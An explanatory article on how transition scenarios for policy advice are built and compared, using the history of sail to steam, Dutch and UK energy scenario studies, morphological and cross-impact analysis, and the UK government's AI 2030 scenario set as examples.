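# Transition scenarios for policy advice, and how to judge whether they differ enough

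## What transition scenarios are and why they come in sets

A transition scenario is a reasoned story of how a society might move from one way of meeting a need, such as transport or electricity, to another. It is not a forecast. Ministries, planning agencies and researchers usually write several at a time, because roads, ports and power grids last for decades and nobody knows what conditions they will face. A scenario set is a group of these stories that people compare when deciding on policy.

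### A transition: from sail to steam

"Transition" has a fairly strict meaning in this field. Geels (2001), in *Technological transitions as evolutionary reconfiguration processes*, uses it for major technological changes in how a society fulfils a function. These involve changes in habits of use, regulation, supply networks, infrastructure and cultural meaning as well as new machines. His case study is shipping, mainly British, between 1780 and 1900.

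In the late eighteenth century, a captain who owned his ship often sailed to a foreign port without knowing whether he would find any trade there. Ships left when they were full, and an Atlantic crossing took seven weeks, give or take a month. By 1900, large companies ran fleets of iron and steel steamers from central offices and raised their capital by selling shares. They kept their ships to timetables or redirected them by telegraph. Engineers calculated the shape of hulls, which craftsmen had once worked out largely by intuition. Steamships made up 4.7% of registered British tonnage in 1850, 16.6% in 1869 and 51% in 1883.

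Geels explains the change with three levels, and most later work on transitions has borrowed them. One level, the regime, is the established system and the rules and routines that hold it in place. It is hard to shift because its parts fit one another. Screw propellers, for example, shook wooden hulls apart, so they worked best with iron hulls. But iron disturbed the compass, a problem engineers did not properly solve until 1855. Lloyd's, the insurers' register, had no construction rules for iron ships until the same year.

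A niche is a protected place where an alternative can grow while it still cannot compete in the main market. Early marine engines needed so much coal that ships had little room for cargo. Steamboats were still commercially viable on the Hudson River from 1807, where winds were poor and firewood was cheap, and later as tugs that pulled sailing ships in and out of port. From 1838 the British government paid steamship companies to carry mail across the oceans, and this funding let builders experiment for a decade.

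The landscape is the set of wider conditions that affect both the regime and the niches and that nobody in the industry can directly change. Famine in Ireland, the revolutions of 1848 and gold in California and Australia all increased emigration, and steamship lines sought the emigrants' business. Steamers carried 45% of European emigrants in 1863 and 81% in 1866. The Suez Canal opened in 1869, but its winds were too infrequent and unreliable for sailing ships. Within five years, steam's share of the British fleet had almost doubled, to 31.3%.

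Geels argues that a transition happens when developments at these levels link up. He chose the shipping case to illustrate this claim, so the case does not test it, and he calls the levels analytical concepts, not descriptions of reality. They are still useful to a scenario writer, who needs to explain why a new technology might stay in its niche for forty years and then spread beyond it within ten.

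### What a scenario is

A forecast is an estimate of what will actually happen, and there can be little data to base it on, as the shipping figures show. Steam's share rose from 4.7% in 1850 to 9.7% in 1860. A straight line through those two points reaches about 21% in 1883, while a curve that keeps the same percentage growth rate reaches 51%, which happens to match the actual share. A reader in 1860 with only those two figures had no reason to prefer the curve, which also passes 100% in the early 1890s. Neither projection covers coaling stations, docks or who would own the ships.

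The IPCC (2023), the United Nations' climate science panel, describes scenarios as plausible accounts of how the future may develop that rest on a coherent and internally consistent set of assumptions and are neither predictions nor forecasts. Climate researchers use "projection" to mean the simulated response of the climate to a given emissions scenario, according to the *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms* from CPUC, California's utilities regulator. The scenario supplies the assumptions, and a model calculates what follows from them.

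*Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (Dammers, van 't Klooster and de Wit, 2019), a guide from the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, points out that scenario studies suit open discussion better than plans do. A plan commits somebody to act, while scenarios leave room for alternatives and call for no immediate decision. As a rule of thumb, the guide considers a forecast sufficient for developments over five to ten years with few influences at work, such as the size of the Dutch population. It recommends scenarios for developments such as urbanisation over the next ten to fifty years, and what it calls speculation for developments that are more uncertain still, such as a reversal of the Gulf Stream. Geels dates the change from sail to steam on the oceans from 1840 to 1890, a fifty-year span at the upper limit of the range for scenarios.

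*Scenario types and techniques* (2006) sorts scenarios by what the user wants to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a specific target. An exploratory scenario deals with what can happen. One written in 1860 might have described how shipping would develop if steamships never carried more than passengers and mail. A normative scenario starts from a target, such as a regular steam service to Australia, and sets out how to reach it, including where the ships would take on coal. The article also counts forecasts with sensitivity tests as scenarios because many practitioners do, though it concedes that the founders of the method would have objected.

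The distinction matters because the best-known definition of a transition scenario is normative. In her Rotterdam doctoral thesis, *Imagining Sustainability*, Sondeijker (2009) defines transition scenarios as participatory explorations of possible long-term trajectories that include structural change "towards a desired, sustainable future state of the system". "Participatory" means that people with a part in the system help to write them. She says openly that her method aims for stories that create urgency and prompt people to act, rather than plausible or realistic ones.

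Elzen, Geels and colleagues (2002), in *Socio-Technical Scenarios as a tool for Transition Policy*, set no such condition. Their sociotechnical scenario is a story of possible developments built from patterns that historians have found in past transitions. In principle anything can happen in it, including an outcome nobody wanted, as long as each step is plausible under the theory of regime, niche and landscape. The scenario can also help people who have a goal, because it shows why events led to the outcome.

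A set in which every story satisfies Sondeijker's definition can compare routes, actors and versions of sustainability, but it cannot include a transition that stalls, or one that succeeds and turns out badly. That may be fine when the purpose is to bring pioneers together around a vision, and Dammers and colleagues recommend mainly normative scenarios for guiding transitions, with exploratory ones alongside. But a ministry deciding how much public money to put behind a technology also needs to know how the transition could stall or turn out badly. Even Sondeijker's first case study began with two versions of business as usual before it turned to a transition scenario. The broader sense therefore serves policy advice better, because it covers any reasoned story of how a transition might unfold, whether or not anybody wants the outcome.

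### Where the method came from

After the Second World War, Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, which advised the American military, began describing possible futures as stories written as if by people living in them. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, repeat an account in which the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the name. Hollywood had dropped "scenario" in favour of "screenplay", and Kahn liked the emphasis on storytelling over forecasting. Guivarch, Lempert and Trutnevyte (2017), in *Scenario techniques for energy and environmental research*, recount that Gaston Berger was meanwhile developing normative scenarios in France to guide public policy. Large companies took up the practice from the 1960s, most famously Royal Dutch Shell, whose planners used scenarios of discontinuities and surprises to challenge the firm's strategy. Research on transitions came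 much later and under several names, among them "technological transitions", "system innovation" and "transition management", which Geels and Schot (2007) trace to publications from 2001 onwards. Much of this work was Dutch, and the Dutch government soon based its energy policy on transition management, an attempt to steer long-term change through shared visions and small experiments. Scenarios played only a limited part in it at first. Sondeijker, Geurts and colleagues (2006), in *Imagining sustainability*, attribute this to transition experts' belief that existing scenario methods could not handle the complexity of a transition. Elzen and colleagues similarly complained that forecasts made the future too much like the past and often treated each technology in isolation.

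### Why one scenario cannot support advice

Spaniol and Rowland reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions of "scenario" and found that scenarios come in sets, prepared so that each is a meaningful alternative to the others. They drew mainly on one school of practice, the workshop-based tradition associated with Shell. Chermack's *Response to Spaniol and Rowland* (2019) discusses their claims about definitions, theory and methods. A survey of usage can establish only that people write scenarios in sets, not why they need to, which is a matter of logic.

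Advice drawn from a scenario is conditional on the scenario's assumptions. A single scenario keeps those assumptions fixed, so it can't show which of them a policy's success depends on.

Imagine a harbour board in 1860 with two proposals on the table, deeper docks and a coaling depot. Its adviser has written one scenario, in which steamers take over the freight trade, and in that story both investments pay. The board still has no idea why the docks pay. It might be because of steam, or simply because ships are getting bigger. Now add a scenario in which large iron sailing ships keep the freight. The docks still pay and the depot does not. Add another in which trade stagnates, and neither does. With three stories the board can see that the docks depend on growing trade and larger ships, whatever drives them, while the depot is a bet on steam. (The board is invented, but the rivalry was real.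 Improved sailing ships held on to much of the bulk trade for more than a decade after 1870.)

Dammers and colleagues describe a modern case from the Netherlands. Randstad 2040 was a national strategy for the urban belt that includes Amsterdam and Rotterdam. The planners used two scenarios, but both assumed high economic growth. When the financial crisis arrived in 2008, nobody could say which of the planned projects would still be worth their cost to society in a low-growth economy. The project leader explained the choice of scenarios by saying that high growth was a goal as well as a possibility.

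 Two stories that share an assumption cannot reveal how much depends on it, however much they differ elsewhere.

Most cost-benefit analyses of Dutch motorway extensions presented a single scenario, even where the analysts had calculated several. That scenario had the highest traffic growth, but the analyses labelled it a middle-range scenario or a forecast. Readers had no way of knowing that the extensions would bring smaller benefits with less traffic.

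A best estimate with a margin of error can sometimes replace a set of scenarios. But a margin of error needs probabilities, and transitions often involve what Guivarch and colleagues call deep uncertainty, where analysts do not know, or decision-makers cannot agree on, how the main forces work, how likely the various values are, or how to rank the outcomes. Without agreed probabilities, analysts have no sound basis for averaging. Sondeijker and colleagues also argue, more practically, that several scenarios keep options open and protect a government from locking itself into one solution too early.

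Dutch policymakers complain, however, that negotiations between many parties need one simple picture of the future, and that a range of scenarios is too complicated to handle. Sets meant for discussion are therefore small. Team PA's *Scenarios Overview*, written for an energy exercise in Pennsylvania, gives two to four as the usual number. Climate researchers use far more. The IPCC's fifth assessment covered 900 mitigation scenarios, according to the IPCC's *Mitigation scenarios relevant for policymaking*. That is too many for a minister to read, and in a set of only three or four, each scenario has to differ from the others in something that matters to the decision.

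The contrast in a set of scenarios consists of the differences between them, whether in causes, route, actors or outcome. It is adequate when those differences are large enough, and of the right kind, for the policy question. The labels that writers give their scenarios are an uncertain guide to this contrast. Elzen and colleagues wrote two scenarios for transport, one in which a new technology replaces an old one and one in which the whole system changes, and they cite sail and steam as a historical example of plain replacement. But in Geels's longer account, fixed departure times, ship-brokers and professional shipowners had all begun to change shipping before steamers crossed the ocean in any number. The same history could therefore illustrate either scenario, depending on how much of it the writer tells. Researchers have proposed ways to measure the distance between scenarios instead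 of trusting the labels, but someone still has to decide which differences matter.

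## Choosing what the scenarios should differ in

The choice depends on who will use the scenarios, what that user controls and how long the effects of the decision will last. An oil company planning a refinery and a government planning to cut emissions may both worry about the price of oil. But the company has to accept the price, while the government can add a tax to it, so they need different sets of scenarios.

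### Start from the decision

Hughes (2011), in *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios*, compared well-known scenario exercises by how much influence their users had over events. In 1972, Shell's planners concluded that no oil-exporting country had both large reserves and a strong motive to pump more, so a cut in supply was almost certain unless the importing countries reduced their consumption together. Shell lobbied governments to do this and failed, so it could only protect itself. The French government had far more power over its subject, France, when it planned for 1960 to 1965. Its planners described futures they wanted and looked for where the state could act to bring them about. The South African politicians, activists and business people who wrote the Mont Fleur scenarios as apartheid ended could have much influence only by working together, so they used scenarios to find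 common ground.

Hughes calls these three aims protective, proactive and consensus-building. Most governments need some of each. A transport ministry sets fuel duty and builds roads, but it does not set the world oil price or decide what carmakers invent. Before writing any scenario, it is worth listing what the user controls and what it does not.

The period to cover follows from how long the decision will bind people. Dammers and colleagues use offshore wind farms as an example. A turbine lasts about 25 years, so whether it was a good investment depends on fuel prices, rival technologies and European climate policy over all that time. Their guide for the Dutch environmental assessment agency also asks what policymakers want from the scenarios: insight, a basis for discussion, or help in winning commitment to a policy. It then gives four criteria of quality:

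- **Relevance.** The scenarios cover the same theme, area and period as the policy. The agency's national scenarios dealt with the economy, transport and farming but were no use for shipping or nature policy in the North Sea, so it wrote a separate set.
- **Plausibility.** The story is conceivable and logically consistent and has enough detail. It need not be likely.
- **Imaginative power.** Readers learn something new about the future, but the story is not so strange to them that they reject it.
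- **Legitimacy.** The writers have weighed the views of the different parties fairly.

These criteria conflict, most clearly over contrast. Critics dismiss scenarios that explore new developments as science fiction, and complain that plausible ones are only slight extensions of the present.

Starting from the decision is also risky, because the body that commissions the scenarios may rule out the futures it most needs to see. *Decarbonising the UK Revisited* (Gharde, Mander and colleagues, 2026) reports on a comparison of more than 80 British energy scenarios from 2000 to 2009 with what had happened by 2022. Energy demand had fallen from the equivalent of 147 million tonnes of oil in 2002 to 116 million, and only one scenario had included demand close to that level. Many scenarios had included large-scale carbon capture at coal plants by 2022, but Britain had none. Renewable energy had grown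 more than tenfold, which was more than in most of the scenarios.

Ten experts discussed these results at a workshop, and several blamed the way the studies were commissioned. One modeller recalled that government departments had brought their own framing to the early studies. Another thought it had been reasonable to expect carbon capture to succeed. Ten people's recollections are weak evidence of the cause, but the scenarios were clearly narrow. An article in New Energy World based on the same research advises planners to ask for scenarios made by different methods. Most of the old scenarios were built by finding the cheapest energy system, while the only set that covered energy demand as low as today's was built by working backwards from a target.

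### Five kinds of contrast

Scenarios can differ in at least five ways, and each suits a different question. The invented harbour board of 1860, which was choosing between deeper docks and a coaling depot, could have asked for scenarios that differed in any of these ways.

| What differs | Question the set answers | A version for the harbour board |
|---|---|---|
| Outside conditions | Which choices hold up whatever happens around us? | Trade grows, or it stagnates |
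| Route to a fixed goal | How could we get there, and what is in the way? | Steamers replace sailing ships one for one, or scheduled lines reorganise the whole trade |
| Leading actors | Who has to act, and whom should we support? | Government mail contracts pay for the first ocean steamers, or private investors do |
| Outcome | Which decisions separate success from failure? | Steam takes over freight, or never gets beyond passengers and mail |
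| The user's own policy | What difference does our action make? | The board builds the coaling depot, or it does not |

*Transition pathways to a low carbon economy* (Foxon, Burgess and colleagues, 2010) presents three pathways that differ in who leads the transition. All three aim at the same British target, an 80% cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. In Market Rules, the government sets broad goals and large energy companies do most of the rest. In Central Co-ordination, the government directs the change itself. In Thousand Flowers, local councils and citizens' groups develop small grids and energy service companies. The paper also draws on interviews with 32 people from across the energy field, who disagreed about the government's role. People in the market wanted it to set a strong framework and then disappear, while those in civil society wanted it to lead. Scenarios that differed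 only in technologies would have missed this disagreement, even though its outcome could determine which technologies get built.

The Mont Fleur group chose scenarios with different outcomes. Political or economic failures led to bad results in three of its stories. In the fourth, "Flight of the Flamingos", an inclusive political settlement and cautious economic policies led to lasting growth. Hughes points out that the participants learned as much from the failures as from the success.

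### Outside conditions and the four-box method

The usual way to build a set around outside conditions is to cross two uncertain factors and write a story for each of the four combinations. Bruggink (2005), in *The next 50 years*, gives a full example for energy in Europe. He wrote it for ECN, a Dutch energy research centre that had to decide which technologies to work on. The method has six steps:

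1. List the factors outside the user's control that could change the results of the decision.
2. Choose two critical uncertainties, meaning factors that matter a great deal and whose course nobody knows.
3. Give each factor two opposite courses.
4. Cross them, which makes four boxes.
5. Write a story for each box, explaining how its two conditions came about and what followed.
6. Ask what each story means for the decision.

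Several Dutch agencies already had sets of four scenarios built on two axes, and Bruggink considered using those. The axes came from the IPCC's 2000 emissions scenarios. One was whether the world became more global or more regional, and the other was whether private profit or public responsibility came first. He rejected these sets because change in them was gradual, so nothing forced a break from established patterns in the energy system. He also objected that economic growth drove everything else in them, whereas in a transition new technology can also alter growth. The future of the port of Rotterdam, for example, depended on whether Europe chose clean fossil fuels or fuels made from plants.

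He wanted events that could shift the system onto a new path, and he picked two that might happen between 2010 and 2020: a peak in world oil production and a failure to agree on a climate policy to follow the Kyoto Protocol. He needed to show only that both were plausible, not that either was likely, and he spent two chapters making that argument.

| | Climate policy fails | Climate policy succeeds |
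|---|---|---|
| **Oil production peaks** | *Firewalled Europe*: a return to coal and nuclear power | *Sustainable Trade*: large-scale trade in renewable energy |
| **Oil production keeps up with demand** | *Fossil Trade*: business as usual, with coal gradually gaining ground | *Fenceless Europe*: many energy sources side by side |

For the last step, Bruggink sketched a Dutch project to suit each box: a nuclear plant supplying heat and power on the island of Texel, coal refineries in the port of Rotterdam, biomass grown in an estuary, and Amsterdam as a gateway for hydrogen. Few research centres could afford to back all four, which shows that the scenarios differed in ways that mattered to the decision ECN had to make.

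Roth (2024) objects that even sophisticated scenario designs often reduce the future to two key factors. Bruggink's scenarios, for example, have no separate axis for the cost of solar panels. Giving a factor only two opposite outcomes also leaves out those in between. Governments reached a climate agreement in Paris in 2015, but carbon dioxide is building up in the atmosphere at about twice the rate that would keep warming below 1.5°C, according to Gharde and colleagues. Neither "fails" nor "succeeds" describes this outcome well. Writers can use more factors, as the UK government did in its AI scenarios, but the number of combinations then grows quickly and someone has to narrow them down.

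### The charge of macro-bias

A more serious objection is that the course of events can depend too heavily on large background factors such as economic growth, environmental awareness or the oil price, while the people and firms in the story only react to them. Elzen and colleagues call this macro-bias. It makes the endings unsurprising and "somewhat tautological". Geels, McMeekin and Pfluger, in *Socio-technical scenarios as a methodological tool to explore social and political feasibility*, give the example of a scenario in which the world meets its climate targets under environmentalist values, international cooperation and high growth. Such a scenario shows a minister that good conditions lead to good results, but not what to do.

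Bruggink's set is partly open to this charge, because it is unsurprising that Europe uses more renewable energy once climate policy is assumed to succeed. The oil axis is more informative. After oil production peaks, Europe turns to coal and nuclear power in one story and to traded renewables in another, so expensive oil does not favour clean energy by itself. Bruggink reached this conclusion by reasoning and did not confirm it with a model, but unlike a tautology, it can at least be disputed.

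There is still a good reason to vary outside conditions, because a policy has to survive them. When a ministry tests a motorway against high and low economic growth, it assumes the growth and works out the motorway's costs and benefits, which nobody knew beforehand. The tautology is harmless here because the ministry isn't using the scenarios to find out how much the economy will grow.

So the criticism applies most to scenarios meant to show how a transition happens, and least to those that test a particular decision. Shell in 1972 had little control over the oil market and needed to know what it might face. A government trying to bring about a transition has more control, and learns little from a story in which public attitudes change by themselves. Bruggink distinguishes shaping strategies, which help bring about a future the user wants, from hedging strategies, which limit the damage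 from one the user fears. Four scenarios defined by outside conditions are a good basis for hedging, but shaping needs a story about how people change those conditions.

### One target, two routes: UK electricity to 2050

Geels and colleagues wrote two versions of such a story for British electricity. Both cut greenhouse gas emissions by 80% between 1990 and 2050, so the set compares two ways of meeting the same target. In Pathway A, the incumbents (established utilities working with the government) replace dirty technologies with clean ones and leave most of the system as it is. In Pathway B, new entrants such as community groups, farmers and new firms take the lead, and ownership, habits and the layout of the grid change too.

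The researchers began with a neutral pathway, which computer models calculated to be the cheapest way to meet the target. Onshore wind grew to 326 terawatt-hours in 2050, or 70% of British demand, and no new nuclear plants were built. They then changed the inputs to fit each route. For route A, they added three large nuclear plants by hand, because the modelling produced none at the assumed cost. They also assumed cheap carbon capture, reduced the land available for turbines, and subsidised offshore wind until it cost no more than onshore. For route B, they ruled out carbon capture and new nuclear plants, lowered demand until 2030, and made solar panels cheaper to finance.

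| In 2050 | Pathway A: incumbents | Pathway B: new entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | 65% of demand, onshore and offshore together | 63% of supply from onshore wind alone, plus some offshore |
| Nuclear | About 12% of generation | None |
| Solar | Very little | About 11% of generation |
| Biomass | Large plants with carbon capture | Small local plants, without it |

Many of these figures follow directly from the researchers' assumptions. Nuclear power remains in A because they put it there, and B has none because they banned it. Onshore wind, by contrast, expanded rapidly in A as well, even though the researchers had reduced the land available for it and made offshore wind equally cheap.

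They then compared the model results with events in Britain to find what they call transition bottlenecks, where a technology must grow quickly in the model but is struggling in reality. Onshore wind was the clearest case. The share of wind farm proposals that won planning approval had fallen from 73% in 2007 to 50% in 2012, and in 2015 a new government stopped new subsidies. The same government scrapped a £1 billion scheme for carbon capture, which A relied on. Hinkley Point C, the first new nuclear plant in the government's programme, had been delayed from 2018 to 2025 because of trouble financing its £18 billion cost.

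The two stories describe different ways people might clear these bottlenecks. In A, utilities consult residents properly and pay them 2.5% of a wind farm's revenue, while an alliance of power, car and computing firms gives the government political backing. In B, local people object to big companies' plans, and the companies respond by sharing ownership with farmers and community groups.

The most useful finding for a minister is that both routes need much more onshore wind, so the government would have to reverse its policy whichever kind of company it prefers to work with. Better consultation and compensation may be enough to win consent in Pathway A, while Pathway B also calls for new forms of ownership and support for newcomers. Relying on nuclear power looked risky. The government expected 113 terawatt-hours from it in 2035, but even Pathway A had only 65, and it had that much mostly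 because the researchers had insisted on nuclear power.

The agreement on onshore wind depends on cost assumptions that all three model runs shared. Auction prices for offshore wind fell by more than half in the two years after 2015, and the case for onshore wind would weaken if they kept falling. The researchers also admit that the models may have underestimated solar power, and that they had to stretch the story of B to explain so much enthusiasm for turbines. They left out political shocks and said little about how people use electricity, although most of the older British scenarios had missed the fall in demand.

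Another problem with the design is that the routes differ both in who leads and in how deep the change goes, so a reader cannot tell which of these causes a given difference between them. Incumbents could lead a deep change, and newcomers could simply sell a cleaner product. The researchers ran into this problem when they could not believe in a complete switch from utilities to communities, and so gave B partnerships between the two. A third scenario, in which utilities lead the wider change, would have helped to separate the effects. With only two, the scenarios are best read as comparing combinations of leadership and depth of change.

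### Policy inside or outside the story

Geels and colleagues include government policy in their scenarios, but many official scenarios leave new policy out. Dutch planners commonly assume that present national policy continues, so that they can add a proposed measure and see what difference it makes. This only works if users know about the assumption, and Dammers and colleagues report that many Dutch policy documents and investment plans copied the figures without taking it into account. For example, if a scenario projects traffic in 2040 under today's fuel taxes, a ministry that doubles the tax but still builds roads for that much traffic will build too many. The scenarios also need updating when policy changes. After the Paris Agreement, planners had to revise one of the Dutch water scenarios, which had assumed a weaker climate policy.

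Leaving policy out also hides how a policy becomes possible and what it leads to. Hughes, Mers and Strachan (2009), in *Review and Analysis of UK and International Low Carbon Energy Scenarios*, found this weakness throughout the 21 studies they reviewed. Some started from broad social trends, others showed that a low-carbon system was technically feasible, and others used large computer models. In all three groups, it was hard to tell who was supposed to act. Writers explained events by "strong" or "weak" policy, as if a government could introduce it at any time. Modellers imposed a limit on national emissions, which doesn't correspond to any action a single person or firm could take. Such a limit also makes success look inevitable and draws attention away from the first few steps.

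Hughes and colleagues wanted writers to name the actors, their motives and their connections. Hughes later added that the user should appear in the story as one of the actors. In Geels and colleagues' Pathway A, for example, the government introduces a carbon tax in 2028, after extreme weather has raised public concern. By then carmakers want a clear signal to switch to electric vehicles, investors want long-term certainty, and utilities hope to convert their old coal plants. This detail lets an adviser check each condition. If carmakers show no interest by 2027, for instance, the tax is at risk.

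But a story like this cannot also be used to test the tax, because the writers knew that the target had to be met and so wrote a tax that worked. The adviser therefore needs both arrangements. They first leave out the policy that is up for decision and compare the options under different conditions, then write the preferred option into each story and follow how other people respond. The research project behind the British pair also produced scenarios for German electricity, in which whole mixes of policies play a larger part.

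Which conditions count as outside depends on the user. International climate policy was an outside condition for Bruggink's research centre, but a decision for the governments negotiating it. A user's decision can also change a condition that the adviser treated as outside. For example, the harbour board might treat the growth of steam as beyond its control when it asks whether a coaling depot would pay. But steamers go where they can refuel, so the depot would attract some, and a test that held steam traffic fixed would undervalue it.

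## Reducing many combinations to a few consistent scenarios

Two uncertain factors with two possible courses each make four combinations, few enough to write a scenario for each. Five such factors make 32 combinations, and six factors on a five-point scale make 15,625, which is too many to review one by one. Many of these differ by a single point on a single scale, so most would add nothing to the advice. Others could never happen. Advisers can identify the impossible ones with morphological analysis or cross-impact balance, but they still need to judge separately which few of the rest to use.

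### Ruling out pairs

The astronomer Fritz Zwicky devised morphological analysis at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s. Álvarez and Ritchey (2015), in *Applications of General Morphological Analysis*, trace its spread from engineering design to policy analysis. It has four steps:

1. List the factors that matter.
2. List the possible states of each factor.
3. Take every pair of states from different factors and judge whether both can be true at once.
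4. Discard every combination that contains a forbidden pair, and keep the rest.

In the earlier invented example, three things matter to the harbour board of 1860: whether trade grows or stagnates, whether steam or sail carries most of the freight, and whether there are many or few coaling stations along the routes. That makes eight combinations and twelve pairs of states. The adviser rules out the pair of mostly steam freight and few coaling stations, because steamers burn too much coal to carry most of the freight with few places to refuel. Two combinations contain that pair, one with growing trade and one with stagnant trade, so six remain.

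Judging pairs of states instead of whole combinations saves a lot of work when there are many states. Six factors with five states each give 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs, and each forbidden pair rules out 625 combinations. Five factors with two states each give 40 pairs and only 32 combinations, so judging pairs saves no work, but it still gives the adviser a written reason for each deletion.

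Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, reports that the check can remove 90% or even 99% of the combinations in a typical case. He distinguishes three grounds for forbidding a pair. Some pairs are logically contradictory, such as a monopoly with many competitors, and are safe to delete. Others are ruled out by an empirical judgement, like the one about coal, which depends on current knowledge and may turn out wrong. The rest are ruled out on normative grounds, because someone finds the combination unacceptable. Ritchey wants advisers to use normative bans with care and label them clearly.

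Some analysts grade the consistency of each pair instead of passing or failing it. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of long-term futures for human technology, used a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (high). A language model supplied arguments about the pairs, and people made the decisions.

Checking pairs can also miss a conflict among three factors. If the harbour board can afford any two of deeper docks, a coaling depot and a new breakwater, but not all three, every pair passes the check, and so the combination of all three passes too.

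### Finding combinations that support themselves

A combination of two conditions can be possible but unstable. Freight could travel by sail in a world full of coaling stations, so this combination passes the pair check. But somebody has to pay to keep the stations open, and cheap refuelling attracts steamers. Cross-impact balance, a method from 2001, accounts for such pressures.

Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, sets out the rule. Experts score how each state of one factor affects each state of another, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). For any combination, the analyst adds up the scores that each state receives from the other factors. The combination is consistent if, for every factor, the assumed state scores at least as high as every alternative:

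$$\sum_i C_{ij}(z_i, z_j) \ge \sum_i C_{ij}(z_i, l) \quad \text{for all } j \text{ and } l$$

Here $z_i$ is the state the scenario assumes for factor $i$, and $C_{ij}(z_i, l)$ is the score for that state's effect on state $l$ of factor $j$.

These are invented scores for the harbour. Each row shows the effect of one state on the states of the other two factors.

| If this is true | Trade grows | Trade stagnates | Steam carries freight | Sail carries freight | Many coaling stations | Few coaling stations |
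|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade grows | – | – | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Trade stagnates | – | – | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Steam carries freight | +1 | −1 | – | – | +2 | −2 |
| Sail carries freight | 0 | 0 | – | – | −2 | +2 |
| Many coaling stations | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | – | – |
| Few coaling stations | 0 | 0 | −2 | +2 | – | – |

The combination of growing trade, freight under sail and many coaling stations fails because it assumes sail, but steam scores higher. Steam scores +3 (+1 from growing trade and +2 from the stations), while sail scores −3. With few stations instead, steam scores −1 (+1 from trade and −2 from the stations) and sail scores +1, so sail is consistent with the rest of the scenario. Few stations also score higher than many, at +1 against −1. The two states of trade tie at zero, which the rule allows, so this combination passes.

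Only three of the eight combinations pass:

- Trade grows, steam carries the freight, and there are many coaling stations.
- Trade grows, sail carries the freight, and there are few coaling stations.
- Trade stagnates, sail carries the freight, and there are few coaling stations.

These fit the three stories that showed the board why its docks would pay. But the result is sensitive to the scores. Suppose an expert thinks trade affects the choice of ship more strongly and changes those scores from 1 to 3. With growing trade and few stations, steam now receives +3 and −2, which beats sail, so the second story disappears. In the two that remain, growing trade always comes with steam, so the board can no longer tell whether its docks depend on trade or on steam.

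The method's main advantage is that it captures indirect effects. Weimer-Jehle gives the example of five acquaintances who each approve of a statement, reject it or have no opinion. Only two of the 243 possible combinations are consistent. In one, nobody has an opinion. In the other, Nancy and Max approve of the statement while Tom, Ray and Helen reject it. Tom and Ray take the same position in both, although neither directly influences the other.

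Real studies are much larger. Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues (2020), in *Socio-technical energy scenarios*, put the typical size at 10 to 20 factors with two to four states each, which gives thousands to billions of combinations. They cite a few comparisons in which the method found futures that workshop groups had overlooked, but warn that it takes a lot of time.

Even a strict rule can leave far too many scenarios. *Integrative Scenario Assessment as a Tool to Support Decisions in Energy Transition* (Kopfmüller, Weimer-Jehle and colleagues, 2021) starts from a German study that found 4,869 consistent scenarios to 2050. It takes the four that the study had singled out and adds two. Both additions have the same population and economic growth as the scenario that met the government's energy targets, so that these powerful factors could not hide the effects of weaker ones. Within that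 limit, the researchers chose the scenarios with the highest and lowest ratings for social sustainability. One fell slightly below the original study's consistency threshold once the scores were final, but they kept it because its consistency was still acceptable.

Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) point out in *Polyscene* that both methods produce an end state without the events that lead to it. An end state can be consistent but impossible to reach in the time available. Their program therefore builds scenarios one event at a time and checks its rules at every step. In their simplified version of the 1973 oil crisis, for example, an oil cartel can impose an embargo and can also split up, but an embargo cannot stay in force after a split.

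Abdelwahed and colleagues tested the program on relations among six countries from 1 January 2021. The countries form 15 pairs, each at war or not, which makes 32,768 combinations. With a limit of five events, the program reached eight outcomes, including each of the three wars that broke out among the countries in the next five years. This was not a real forecast, because the researchers already knew how those years had turned out. In a similar test on shipping, the program missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

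### The UK government's AI scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science, or GO-Science, combined morphological analysis with workshops to write five scenarios for AI up to 2030. It worked quickly, because it wanted them ready for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. More than 70 experts contributed. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the steps:

1. Research and workshops produced 27 uncertainties, which the team grouped into five: capability, access, safety, level of use and global cooperation.
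2. The team gave each of the five two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It admitted that this was "unrealistically binary".
3. It compared every outcome with every other and discarded the combinations that were especially implausible or incoherent. That left 13.
4. Experts voted on the 13 to help choose the five most diverse and informative.

The consistency check removed 19 of the 32 combinations, or 59%, well short of Ritchey's 90%. The vote then cut the remaining 13 scenarios to five, a choice among 1,287 possible sets. So the vote shaped the result at least as much as the check did. Voting is also a risky way to get diversity, because diversity is a property of the whole set. If each expert picks the most interesting scenarios one by one, the selected scenarios may be alike.

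GO-Science also left new UK policy out of the scenarios so that departments could test their own ideas against them. Most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government action, so GO-Science chose not to include a largely favourable scenario. Global cooperation scored no higher than 3 out of 5 in any of the five scenarios, so a department could not use them to find out how its plans would fare in a cooperative world.

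GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, updates the scenarios. There are now six critical uncertainties, because the team separated job losses from AI use. This exposed a problem in one of the earlier scenarios, "AI Disrupts the Workforce", which scored only 3 for use. GO-Science raised the score to 5, reasoning that many firms would have to adopt AI before job losses became widespread. Checking factors against each other could not have revealed this inconsistency in 2023, when use and job losses were part of the same factor.

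Each uncertainty now has a score from 1 to 5, with 1 and 5 marking the plausible limits for 2030. Even a capability score of 1 means AI that is substantially better than in 2026.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
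| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(These scores come from the narratives. An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access.)

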